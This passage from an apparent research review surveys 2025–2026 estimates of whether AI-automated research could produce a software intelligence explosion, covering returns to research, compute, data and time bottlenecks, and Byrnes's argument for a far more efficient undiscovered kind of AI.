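Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) estimates the gain from reasoning training. In it, Ho and Arden Berg plotted how the scores of OpenAI's earlier models rose with training compute, then used that trend to estimate how much compute GPT-4o, the probable basis of o1, would have needed to match o1. On a test of difficult science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much. Across several tests and pairs of models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times,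 with 10 in the middle. The reasoning training itself probably added less than 20 percent to the compute.

A tenfold gain is about two years of progress at the older rate of threefold a year. Ho and Berg thought it plausibly larger than the gain from the transformer, which is true on the estimate of 7.2 but not on the MIT figures. Unlike the transformer's gain, it comes partly from models thinking for longer each time someone uses them, which takes more computation. One version of Anthropic's Claude wrote 10 to 20 times as much text when it thought for longer. Judging by that model, the training and the longer thinking each contributed roughly threefold. The benefit was large in mathematics but close to nothing in creative writing or in guessing where a photograph was taken.

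It is harder to tell whether reasoning training did more than raise performance once. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best models' scores on its combined index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. A single tenfold gain would raise scores once without making them grow faster afterwards, so a lasting acceleration suggests that reasoning training made a series of further improvements possible. But the acceleration began five months before o1's release, and companies were also spending much more on reinforcement learning, so the idea cannot explain all of it.

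In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimated from OpenAI's results that matching the benefit of 100 times as much thinking takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. The early gains took little compute because developers had started from almost nothing. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that this estimate rests on little data and that reinforcement learning has probably become more efficient since.

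Reasoning training also depended on earlier scaling. A model has to succeed sometimes before it can learn from its successes, so the same method would probably have done little for GPT-2. By 2024 models were much larger, and a modest amount of extra training brought out abilities that years of spending had made possible. Even so, OpenAI's lead was short, as the Chinese company DeepSeek nearly matched o1 within months.

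## 2025 to 2026: Whether automated research would outrun diminishing returns

People did nearly all the research that produced the transformer, better training data and reasoning models. If AI systems took over that work, every gain in efficiency would let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, but the easiest ideas would already be used up. In 2025, Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* expressed the balance between these two effects as a single number that researchers can try to estimate.

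It begins with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers contain enough ideas to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two AIs finish it in a month and a half. If that pattern continues, each doubling comes faster than the last, and the number of AIs becomes infinite eight months after the start. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months, and progress keeps slowing.

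### Deriving the threshold

The general version uses Jones's equation again, with R, for research effort, in place of L:

dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

As before, A is software efficiency, δ sets the general pace, λ accounts for duplicated work, and β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Each time A doubles, the percentage growth that the same researchers can produce falls by a factor of 2^β.

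Suppose first that people do the research, and that effort and efficiency both grow at steady percentage rates, g_R and g_A. Dividing the equation by A gives g_A = δ · R^λ · A^(−β). The left side is constant, so the growth of R^λ must exactly cancel the growth of A^β. That requires λ · g_R = β · g_A, and therefore

r = g_A / g_R = λ/β

If efficiency grows one and a half times as fast as effort, it doubles one and a half times for each doubling of effort. In this steady state, cumulative effort grows at the same rate as current effort, so either measure gives the same ratio. Researchers can therefore estimate r from the history of human research, before AI takes over the work.

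Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, R grows in proportion to A, so the exponent k in the growth equation equals 1 + λ − β. Progress therefore accelerates if r, the ratio of λ to β, is above 1 and fades if r is below 1. The difference between λ and β determines how sharply progress accelerates.

With λ = 1, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. That factor is 0.79 for r = 1.5 and 1.35 for r = 0.7. If the first doubling takes six months, the two cases soon have little in common:

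| | r = 1.5 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent k | 1.33 | 0.57 |
| First doubling | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second doubling | 4.8 months | 8.1 months |
| Third doubling | 3.8 months | 10.9 months |
| Tenth doubling | 3 weeks | 7 years |
| First ten doublings together | 26 months | 27 years |

In the first case, an unlimited number of doublings would fit within about 29 months (6 ÷ (1 − 0.794)). In the second, that period would bring a tenfold gain.

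Progress could still be fast with r below 1. Eth and Davidson expect the first doubling after full automation to take about a month, because the AI workforce would be so large. Even with r = 0.7, software would then improve about thirtyfold in the first year. They think the best AI systems were already improving at roughly this rate from software and extra computing power combined. If the first doubling took three days and r were 0.9, the first year would bring about five years of progress, the second a year and a half, and the third one year.

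The value of r also could not stay above 1 forever, because there is a limit to how much a given set of chips can do, and at that limit r is zero. Eth and Davidson suspect the limit is far off. By common estimates, a human brain performs about 10^24 operations between birth and age 30, while the largest AI training runs in early 2025 took close to 10^26. If those brain estimates are roughly right, training could become a hundred times as efficient before it matched human learning.

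### Estimates of r

Eth and Davidson took most of their figures from earlier work by Epoch AI on how fast algorithms had improved and how fast each field had grown:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under fixed constraints) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, by amount of practice needed | 1.6 |
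| Solvers for logic puzzles | 3.5 |

Only image recognition and reinforcement learning involve the kind of neural networks behind current AI. The figures also leave out improvements made after the main training run, and they count efficiency gains in existing abilities but not new abilities. Eth and Davidson thought each omission might justify doubling r, raising their range to about 1 to 4. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 because the historical gains came while computing power was growing quickly. They put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 30 to 60 percent, if hardware stayed fixed and nobody intervened. Their adjustments are educated guesses, and they change r by more than the distance between most of the estimates and the threshold.

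Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, made new estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They measured research effort by the number of papers in each subfield, and output by how fast the compute or data needed for a given performance had fallen. Because they had only an average rate of improvement for output, not yearly figures, they used Bayesian inference, which starts from a broad range of possible values and narrows it to those that fit the evidence.

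The central estimates for the three subfields run from 1.2 to 1.9, with language models the highest. The uncertainty is large. The 90 percent interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, starts just above the threshold, but the intervals for the other two subfields start below it, at 0.73 and 0.38.

Counting papers also misses ideas that come from elsewhere. For example, transformers use shortcut connections between layers that owe a lot to work in computer vision. So Ho and Whitfill tried a second measure, OpenAI's staff and computing power between 2022 and 2025. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and computing power about 3.7-fold. With computing power weighted at two thirds, roughly its share of research spending, effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. Efficiency grew threefold a year, so r is ln 3 / ln 3.2, or about 0.95. This measure misses academic research, which OpenAI also draws on. Academic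 effort has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including it would raise r.

Their most damaging correction is for compute. If compute makes up two thirds of research effort, doubling the number of AI researchers without adding chips multiplies effort by only 2^(1/3), a 26 percent increase. That divides r by three. The estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 fall to 0.4 to 0.6, and OpenAI's falls to 0.3, all far below the threshold. But the correction treats the compute available for experiments as fixed, and more efficient software would also let each experiment use less of it. If the number of useful experiments grew as fast as the number of AI researchers, r would need no correction. So the answer depends less on the history of AI research than on whether researchers can learn what they need from experiments that use less compute.

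Another problem is that these estimates measure the compute needed to train a model, while the number of AI researchers that fit on the available chips depends on the compute needed to run one. Eth and Davidson point out that if an idea makes a language model half the size, running it takes half as much compute and training it takes a quarter as much, because smaller models also need less text. If every improvement worked this way, a fourfold gain in training efficiency would only double the workforce, and r would have to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate. In image recognition, however, training and running efficiency improved at almost the same rate. Companies can also use more efficient training to build a more capable model instead of a smaller one, and one brilliant researcher may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones.

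### Ten times faster in 17 months

Chan and colleagues used the Ho and Whitfill estimates to estimate how quickly progress might accelerate after full automation. Averaged over the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so r is about 1.4 and k is 1.39. Each doubling would then take 76 percent as long as the one before. They assumed that the first doubling would take 4.5 months, the recent doubling time for training efficiency. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start, and a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

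The result is more fragile than it looks. Ho and Whitfill warn that the data cannot determine λ and β separately, and hope only that the ratio is reliable. A λ of 1.40 is implausible, since doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. Halving both exponents leaves r unchanged but halves the difference between λ and β, so the tenfold speed-up takes about 32 months. With the original figures, the formula reaches infinity only two months after the speed-up passes tenfold, which suggests that the equation is already close to the point where it stops being useful.

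The 17-month calculation may be too cautious, however, because it starts at today's pace of research, as if the AI workforce made no difference on its first day. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. AI systems use about 500,000 tokens on a research task that takes a person a working day. If expert-level AI cost no more to run than current models, the company could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten.

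Putting the workforce into the equation gives an implausible result. With λ = 1.40, a thousand times as many researchers would make progress almost 16,000 times as fast. As Ho and Whitfill point out, even infinitely many excellent researchers couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes, because experiments take time and some discoveries have to come before others. Economists designed the equation for inputs that grow by a few percent a year.

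Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* simulated the same process under many different assumptions. It found that AI progress, averaged over one year, could easily be more than three times as fast as recently and might be more than ten times as fast, but would not be 30 times as fast "absent a major paradigm shift". About half of recent progress came from software, so making three years' worth of total progress in one year without more or better chips would take six years' worth of software progress.

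### What researchers would have to measure

All these estimates describe a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues asked whether the feedback sustains itself now, while people still do much of it. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

(return to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of efficiency on capability) > 1

The first factor is r. Under full automation, research effort grows in step with efficiency, so the product of the other two factors is 1 and only r matters. In 2026, their product is less than 1.

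Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1 because efficiency and research inputs had both been growing about threefold a year. They measured capability with Epoch AI's combined index, on which doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points, and assumed that doubling efficiency adds the same. Each doubling of efficiency then takes twice as much research effort as the one before, so the feedback sustains itself only if a gain of 4.5 points doubles research effort, an increase of about 15 percent per point.

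To see how close companies were, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Over roughly that period, the speed-up that Anthropic's engineers attributed to AI rose from almost nothing to fourfold, or 9 percent per point. At that rate, doubling efficiency would raise research effort by nearly 50 percent, short of the 100 percent required. The fourfold figure comes from a survey of the engineers and is very likely too high, so the true increase in research effort is very likely smaller still.

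However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, each of those would have been worth 19 percent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the value of each point has been rising, so their result is much less reassuring about the next two years than about the past two.

They also warn that the acceleration could be narrow. AI might keep getting better at tasks with quick, clear feedback, such as making training code run faster, but improve much less at work that is harder to check. Because the feedback loop needs only the first kind of ability, it could continue without producing superintelligence, which needs both.

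Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reached a similar threshold by a different route. Burtsev asks what happens to one small improvement as its effects pass from each generation of AI to the next, much as an epidemiologist asks how many people each patient infects:

reproduction number = χ · a / σ

Here a is how much the improvement could raise the productivity of later research, χ is the share of that gain that survives testing and makes it into the next system, and σ is how much harder the improvement makes further progress. Suppose an improvement could make later research 12 percent more productive, but a quarter of that gain is lost because people can't check the AI's work fast enough. If the improvement also makes further progress 10 percent harder, the remaining 9 percent gain is too small to offset this, and the reproduction number is 0.9. If the company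 fixes its checking process so that none of the gain is lost, the number rises to 1.2 with the same AI.

Researchers following the two papers would therefore look for different evidence. Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve and how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI. Without a proper trial, they suggest asking managers how much faster their research could go with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Companies could supply most of this from existing records. Burtsev wants to know what share of AI-generated improvements reaches the next model, how long that takes, and how much of the benefit passes to other companies. Nobody has good estimates of these quantities yet, but such estimates would show where the feedback is weak.

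The last item matters because companies can cross the threshold together even when none would alone. Suppose each of two companies has an internal reproduction number of 0.7 and gains another 0.4 from the other's improvements. Their combined reproduction number is 1.1, so an estimate based on one company's records could miss the explosion.

In both papers, the speed of progress is a poor guide to whether it sustains itself. Burtsev notes that a large enough research budget can produce fast progress with a reproduction number below 1, and that a number slightly above 1 may at first look like ordinary growth. In one of Burtsev's simulations, the number never reaches 1, yet feedback still shortens the time to superintelligence from 96 years to 74. The settings are illustrative, so these figures are not forecasts, but they show that weak feedback can speed up progress substantially.

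### What a decisive insight would change

A one-off jump in A leaves r unchanged, just as it leaves k unchanged in the growth equation. Suppose an insight makes the software ten times as efficient on the day AI takes over research. In the earlier example with r = 1.5, the next doubling takes 2.8 months instead of 6, and the formula reaches infinity after 13.5 months instead of 29. With r = 0.7, the next doubling takes 16 months, and the insight saves only the 29 months that ordinary progress would have needed to reach the same efficiency.

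But the equation makes research harder as A rises, whatever made it rise. A lucky leap therefore uses up the easy ideas just as if researchers had found them one by one, and a real insight might leave most of them untouched. To allow for this, write A = B · D, where D is the leap and B is everything else, and let difficulty depend only on B:

dB/dt = δ · R^λ · B^(1−β), with R proportional to B · D

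The leap now multiplies the pace of all later research by D^λ. With r = 0.7, λ = 1 and a tenfold leap, the next doubling takes 18 days. Ordinary improvements raise efficiency 16-fold in the first four months, a gain that would have taken two years at the starting pace. Over the first year they raise it 125-fold, compared with 3.4-fold without the insight. Each doubling still takes 1.35 times as long as the last, so progress slows. On these assumptions, one insight could set off an intelligence explosion in the ordinary sense even though the feedback doesn't sustain itself. The effect is weaker if researchers duplicate one another's work. With λ = 0.5, a tenfold leap makes later research only about three times as fast.

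An insight could also raise r by opening up a set of easier problems. With λ = 1, lowering β from 1.43 to 0.67 raises r from 0.7 to 1.5, so progress accelerates instead of fading. The historical estimates may already include such an effect. By the MIT team's accounting, the transformer supplied 72 percent of the doublings in language-model efficiency up to 2023. Without it, an r of 1.9 would have been about 0.5. If that share is roughly right, keeping r above 1 would require another idea as important as the transformer every so often, and the two claims in the argument would no longer be separate.

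Burtsev models this as a moving frontier. A paradigm can raise capability x only as far as some limit X, and progress gets harder as x approaches X. In one of the simulations, the limit is 1, and the reproduction number has fallen to 0.6 when x reaches 0.6. If a breakthrough then raises the limit to 1.5, the reproduction number jumps to 1.35, and improvements amplify one another again until x reaches about 0.83. After that, the process needs another breakthrough.

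## 2025 to 2026: Tasks, compute, data and time as limits

If r is above 1, progress accelerates once AI does all the research, as long as nothing else runs short. Chan and colleagues discuss four things that could run short: AI able to do the remaining tasks, compute for experiments, data to learn from, and time.

### Tasks only people can do

Jones's equation represents research effort as a single number, which implies that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. For example, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli (2026) finds this implausible and, in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, divides research into many tasks. Capability is the share of those tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much work AI gets done per unit of compute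 on the tasks it can do.

Neither new abilities nor greater efficiency is enough alone. If people still have to do a tenth of the tasks, and research needs every task in fixed proportions, research speeds up at most tenfold, however efficient the AI becomes. If AI gains abilities but no efficiency, the same chips are only spread over more tasks. A company with 1,000 researchers, and chips that can do the work of another 1,000, would then never have more than 2,000 researchers' worth of effort.

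The ceiling rises above tenfold if extra work on some tasks can partly make up for too little work on others. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, ε. At ε = 0, inputs must be used in fixed proportions. Between 0 and 1, a shortage of one input still eventually limits output, but less tightly. At 1 or above, enough of one input can make up for any shortage of the other. With Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, the ceiling in the example is about 370-fold.

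Both kinds of improvement have to outpace the growing difficulty of research:

efficiency returns = λη/β > 1

capability returns = λμ/((1 − ε)β) > 1

As before, λ accounts for duplicated work and β for ideas getting harder to find. When AI technology improves by 1 percent, efficiency rises by η percent and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ percent. The first condition is the familiar r > 1, applied to the cost of running AI. The second requires the ceiling set by the human tasks to double more than once for each doubling of cumulative research effort. The smaller of the two returns eventually determines the pace.

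Tadepalli estimated both from recent trends, then ran 200,000 simulations with the inputs varied across the published evidence:

| | Central estimate | 95 percent interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both at once | | | 49% |

An intelligence explosion occurs in 49 percent of the simulations. Tadepalli warns against treating this figure as the probability of an explosion, because the data are too poor to support such an estimate.

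The efficiency figure compares efficiency growth of about 2.5-fold a year with staff growth of about 2.4-fold, and it is sensitive to the choice of inputs. One of the four estimates behind it, the MIT team's figure for improvements that don't depend on scale, is about a tenth of the others. Without that estimate, the returns would be about 1.26. If research effort included experimental compute, which has grown faster than staff, the returns would be 0.8. Tadepalli calculates that the rate of efficiency progress alone accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty about an explosion.

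Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli starts from METR's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI can complete with a 50 percent success rate. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of that growth to software. Tadepalli then estimates how much work lies in longer tasks. By this estimate, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work still left to people.

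That 60 percent comes from only 15 tasks longer than four hours. Fitting the same curve to tasks longer than one hour gives 30 percent, which would lower the capability returns to about 1.4. If the tasks also had to be done in fixed proportions, the returns would be about 0.5. The method also assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon. METR's tasks have a clear scope and automatic scoring, and much research has neither, so 3.45 is probably too high.

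An insight could give AI an ability it lacks, such as judging which research directions are worth pursuing. At best, AI could then do every task, and an explosion would depend only on the efficiency condition. That condition holds in 56 percent of the simulations, compared with 49 percent for both conditions together, so on these estimates the missing ability is usually not what prevents an explosion. The model may undervalue such an insight, though, because it counts judgment better than any human's only as extra efficiency. Chan and colleagues add that there are no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

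Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies similar factors to research in general, from cancer treatments to software: the share of tasks AI performs, its productivity at them, and the strength of the bottlenecks. Tadepalli's model omits one likely bottleneck in AI research, the compute for training models and testing ideas. Its compute consists only of the chips that run AI researchers.

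### Compute for experiments

More researchers can make better use of the same chips by planning experiments more carefully or thinking harder about the results, but it is unclear how far this can go. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI's objection that if ideas and experiments are complements, each of limited use without the other, an acceleration "could only last until we become bottlenecked on compute". Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of how strongly the two complement each other.

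The strength matters a great deal. Suppose a company spends two thirds of its research budget on compute, then gets unlimited free AI researchers but no more chips. The standard formula gives the greatest possible increase in its research effort as 1.5^(ε/(1 − ε)), where ε now measures substitution between researchers and compute:

| ε | Greatest increase in research effort |
|---|---|
| 0 | none |
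| 0.5 | 1.5-fold |
| 0.8 | 5-fold |
| 0.9 | 38-fold |
| 1 or more | no limit |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate ε from what companies had bought. Researchers' wages have risen while compute has become much cheaper. If compute can easily replace researchers, companies should have responded by giving each researcher much more of it. They collected 27 observations, one per company per year, for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

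Their first specification treats all research compute alike and gives ε = 2.58, which means that companies use about 28 percent more compute per researcher when wages rise by 10 percent relative to the price of compute. On this estimate, a shortage of chips would not stop a software intelligence explosion.

The second specification counts experiments close in size to the company's largest models. Those models grew so quickly that a full-size experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher, even though each calculation became cheaper. Yet companies did not replace experiments with researchers. This gives ε = −0.10, which is impossible in theory but not statistically different from zero. On this estimate, adding any number of researchers would achieve nothing without more large experiments.

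Neither number is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. The second specification depends on the number of full-size experiments, which this assumption holds constant. They acknowledge that the resulting estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which 90 percent of research compute went to experiments and only 10 percent to final training runs. In the first specification, one of Whitfill and Wu's own checks calculates the price of compute differently, which lowers ε from 2.58 to 0.89, across the threshold.

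Whitfill and Wu's threshold is also stricter than it sounds, because it requires progress to keep accelerating. They conclude that this cannot happen with ε below 1 unless a fixed number of human researchers could also make progress accelerate, which they think implausible. But at ε = 0.9, the increase in the table is still 38-fold before the supply of chips limits it, and that would be an intelligence explosion in the ordinary sense.

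The choice between the specifications depends on whether small experiments predict what will work in large models. Suppose a company divides its chips equally between experiments and final training. It can run one full-size experiment for each model it trains, or 1,000 experiments at a thousandth of the size if those are just as informative. More efficient software doesn't change either number, because the company would use the gain to train a better model on the same chips, and a full-size test of that model would need as much compute as before.

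Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed on whether small experiments can predict what works at large scale. Researchers already predict a large model's overall performance from training runs a tiny fraction of its size. But the transformer's advantage grew with scale, so the best ideas can look much less valuable in a small test than they are.

A single insight could help here, such as a theory that predicted large-scale results from tests a tenth the size researchers now need. A company could then run ten times as many tests, and its research could go up to ten times faster if experiments were the only thing holding it back. But Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed gain like this doesn't affect whether an explosion occurs. An explosion would require AI to keep getting better at learning from small tests, so that the tests kept shrinking relative to the final model. Chan and colleagues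 mention two other ways around the limit: approaches that need less compute, and algorithmic progress that needs no experiments at all, such as mathematical proof. But nobody yet knows how to prove that a new training method will produce a better researcher.

### Data

Under the Chinchilla rule, a hundredfold increase in training compute requires about ten times as much text. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, so the demand for text roughly doubles every year, much faster than the internet grows. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that, after 2028, the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress.

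The projection is less of a threat to a software intelligence explosion than to ordinary scaling, because the supply of chips is fixed and training runs needn't keep getting bigger. Some better algorithms also get more out of the same text. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Ho and colleagues argued in 2024 that most algorithmic progress had worked this way, which would mean that data need not become a bottleneck. That is hard to reconcile with Millidge's view that most of the progress came from improving the data itself. If Millidge is right, researchers would have to keep finding new ways to improve the data, because some methods, such as removing the worst web pages, gain little when repeated.

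Human examples have a different shortcoming. People can write out how they solve a problem, but they may have little useful to show an AI that is better at it than they are.

Developers have partly avoided both problems by having models produce their own training material. Training a model to reason about mathematics and programming requires problems and a reliable way to check answers, but no human solutions. AI systems could help write the problems and build the practice environments, so the supply of data could grow along with the AI workforce.

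Much of AI research suits this method because an agent can change a training program, run it, and see whether the model learned faster. Biology suits it less well because checking an idea may require an experiment on living cells that takes weeks and produces noisy results. The data limit may therefore leave the feedback loop running but confine the gains to subjects where results are easy to check, which is the narrow acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues warn about.

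Of the four limits, data is the one a single insight could most plausibly remove. If a new learning method needed only a thousandth as many examples, a subject with a million good examples would be as easy to learn as one with a billion is now. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow AI system might discover such a method while optimizing its scores on research benchmarks, perhaps one that lets a model keep learning while people use it. They think this could quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress.

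The same discovery would ease some of the other limits, since a model that learns from fewer examples needs less computation and a shorter training run. But it would not speed up real-world experiments. If a drug trial takes five years, an AI that can learn everything it needs from one trial still has to wait five years for the results.

### Time

Training a leading model can take three months or more. Adding researchers doesn't shorten the run, and the company can't use the model for research until it ends. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord calls the time for one pass through the feedback loop the generation time. As the earlier example with six-month rounds showed, a fixed generation time rules out infinite growth but not an explosion.

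Long rounds do slow an explosion down, because each improvement has to wait for the end of a round before it can help to find the next. To see by how much, take the earlier case with r = 1.5 and a first doubling of six months, but let the software improve only at the end of each round:

| Length of each round | Months until a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|
| no wait | 26 |
| 1 month | 31 |
| 3 months | 39 |

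With three-month rounds, the gain takes 50% longer. That delay would matter to anyone trying to react, but the gain would still be fast enough to count as an intelligence explosion.

Companies can also keep improving a model after its initial training, with more reinforcement learning, better examples or better tools, and use each version as soon as it is ready. Ord lists several improvement loops that run at different speeds. Building faster chips is slow, retraining a model is quicker, and rewriting the software through which a model uses its tools may be quicker still. It is uncertain how much the fast loops can achieve alone. If a model's initial training limits what later improvements can add, the company eventually needs another long training run.

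More efficient training would shorten that run. If a new method needs a third of the computation, a company can reach the old level of ability in one month instead of three. Eth and Davidson considered AI that keeps shortening its own training in this way. Ord expects training time to reach a minimum, and Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much either workaround can help.

Experiments take time as well, and some have to wait for the results of others. Ten one-week experiments take ten weeks if each is designed using the result of the last, however many researchers the company has. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) argues that the standard growth equations leave out this limit. They allow for duplicated work but still assume that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast.

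Trammell therefore adds a new quantity, parallelization technology, which is whatever helps people or machines divide research, work at the same time, and combine the results. Examples include a good factory simulator, which lets engineers test many changes at once, and software that coordinates teams of AI agents. At any moment, this technology limits how many researchers can do useful work.

What happens after automation then depends on how fast that limit rises. If it rises as fast as the AI workforce, whether there is an explosion still depends on the usual condition, r > 1. If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than AI technology as a whole, the explosion still happens, but later. If it rises just fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely. Knowing that r is above 1 isn't enough to tell which case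 applies. Trammell still thinks automating research will probably produce an explosion.

AIs doing research should be easier to coordinate than human researchers. New copies start with the same knowledge, without years of education, and can share code and results at once. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time jump in how many can work together. But identical copies share blind spots. Trammell writes that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

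An insight could shorten the rounds a lot. An insight into continual learning could let a model use what it learns from its work without waiting for the next training run. An insight into coordination could let many more copies work usefully in parallel. Neither would remove the wait when one experiment depends on the result of another. To shorten that wait, researchers would need faster chips, experiments with fewer steps, or enough understanding to skip some experiments.

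Nobody has measured this limit for AI research. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a fixed period to work on the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently. The group size at which extra agents mostly duplicate one another's work would show how many can usefully work on the problem at once. Running the test again with better coordination software would show how quickly that number can grow.

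## 2025 to 2026: The case for an undiscovered, far more efficient kind of AI

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025) argues that superintelligence will come from an undiscovered kind of AI that needs very little compute, data or time. Large language models need a lot of all three, so shortages would slow research on them. Byrnes expects someone to discover how the new kind works, probably in 5 to 25 years, and thinks it will then go from obscurity to superintelligence within two years.

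His essay is the fullest recent statement of the view that one insight could be decisive. He estimates that more than 95 percent of people working on AI safety and governance instead think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence.

### The cortex as an existence proof

Byrnes's main evidence is the cortex, the folded outer layer of the human brain. It consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons. He believes they all run more or less the same learning algorithm, which starts out random and learns to see, talk and do mathematics from experience. For readers who doubt this, he makes a similar argument about the whole brain. Its design has to fit in a small genome, and evolution had little time to change it after humans and chimpanzees separated. Yet people with the same brain design invented farming, computers and rockets, none of which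 had much to do with life on the African savannah.

Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers of the cortex do. Byrnes points out that anyone with a correct and complete theory could turn it into a program that does everything a cortex does, but the existing programs are toys. He infers that researchers have not yet discovered a "simple(ish) core of intelligence".

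The brain shows that much better learning is possible in at least one respect, the amount of language it needs. Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day has met about 220 million by the age of 20. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), mentions training collections of three trillion tokens, which is roughly 10,000 times as many words as that person has met. The comparison is not entirely fair, because people also learn from sight and touch, and evolution gave them a head start. But with a gap that large, it is hard to conclude that nobody will ever find a better method.

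It is less clear that the better method is simple. In a comment on the essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that the brain seems far more complex to him than a language model.

Byrnes considers language models an inferior method because nearly all their power comes from imitating human text. Imitation quickly gets a model to roughly what people already know, but it is unclear how imitation could take it much further. Someone who hears a sentence she doesn't understand will usually notice and ask about it, whereas training on that sentence makes a model more likely to produce it. Children who grow up without a grammatical language invent one together, as deaf children in Nicaragua did. Byrnes says a language model trained without grammatical text would never do that.

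Byrnes expects an AGI to be able to think of a business, found it and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. As far as anyone knows, no AI has done this. Byrnes thinks language models never will, however much developers add to them, but he does not argue for this belief in the essay.

### One graphics card and 30 years of work

Byrnes guesses that an AI with human ability and speed could run on about one gaming graphics card, and could even learn from scratch on it. He expects training to take a thousandth of the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-4, or about 2 × 10^22 operations. Jacob Cannell (2023), in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, worked from the size and speed of the brain and got 10^24 to 10^26. To compare the two, suppose that a team has ten data-centre chips, each doing 10^15 operations a second without a break, and pays $200,000 for 3 × 10^23 operations,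 a price that a commenter on Byrnes's essay gave in 2025:

| | Byrnes | Cannell, low | Cannell, high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations to train a human-level AI | 2 × 10^22 | 10^24 | 10^26 |
| Time on ten chips | 23 days | 3 years | 320 years |
| Cost | $13,000 | $670,000 | $67 million |

If Byrnes is right, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train a superintelligence once they knew the method, and he sees little hope of regulating them. At Cannell's highest figure, only a well-funded organisation could do so. Cannell's numbers imply that matching one brain takes about a hundred of the best chips of 2023, because the brain has about a hundred times the memory of one chip and uses it about a hundred times as fast. Byrnes's lower figure depends on his opinions about which of the brain's computations matter. Until somebody knows the algorithm, the estimates could easily be wrong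 by a factor of a thousand in either direction.

Byrnes's estimate of the remaining research is more unusual. He expects superintelligence to take another 0 to 30 person-years once the new method does anything that looks like progress towards AGI. Even at the upper figure, fifteen people could do the work in two years. By his account, the forecast *AI 2027*, which assumes that language models keep improving, puts the same stretch at millions of person-years.

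Byrnes expects most of the work to come before anyone is impressed. Language models already do so much that a rival method has to be very capable to attract attention, and a method that doesn't copy people has to build up its understanding from nothing. He argues that any obstacle serious enough to stop such a method short of superintelligence would already have stopped it from using language or doing useful research. He compares this to AlphaZero, which was hard to get to the level of a skilled player but needed very little extra work to far surpass everyone.

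Developers could also improve a human-level program in some obvious ways, such as giving it more artificial neurons, running it faster, or making copies and merging what the copies learned. If they got stuck, they could turn to some 100,000 papers on the details of the brain, which would make much more sense once somebody understood the outline of how it works.

Byrnes expects training to take a couple of weeks, so he thinks two years is a high estimate for the time from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence. He does not rule out an AI going from one to the other within a week, in a single training run. The developers would have little reason to sell early versions, because they would hardly need the money and could use the time to make the next version much better. Most people might therefore not see the new AI at work until it was superintelligent.

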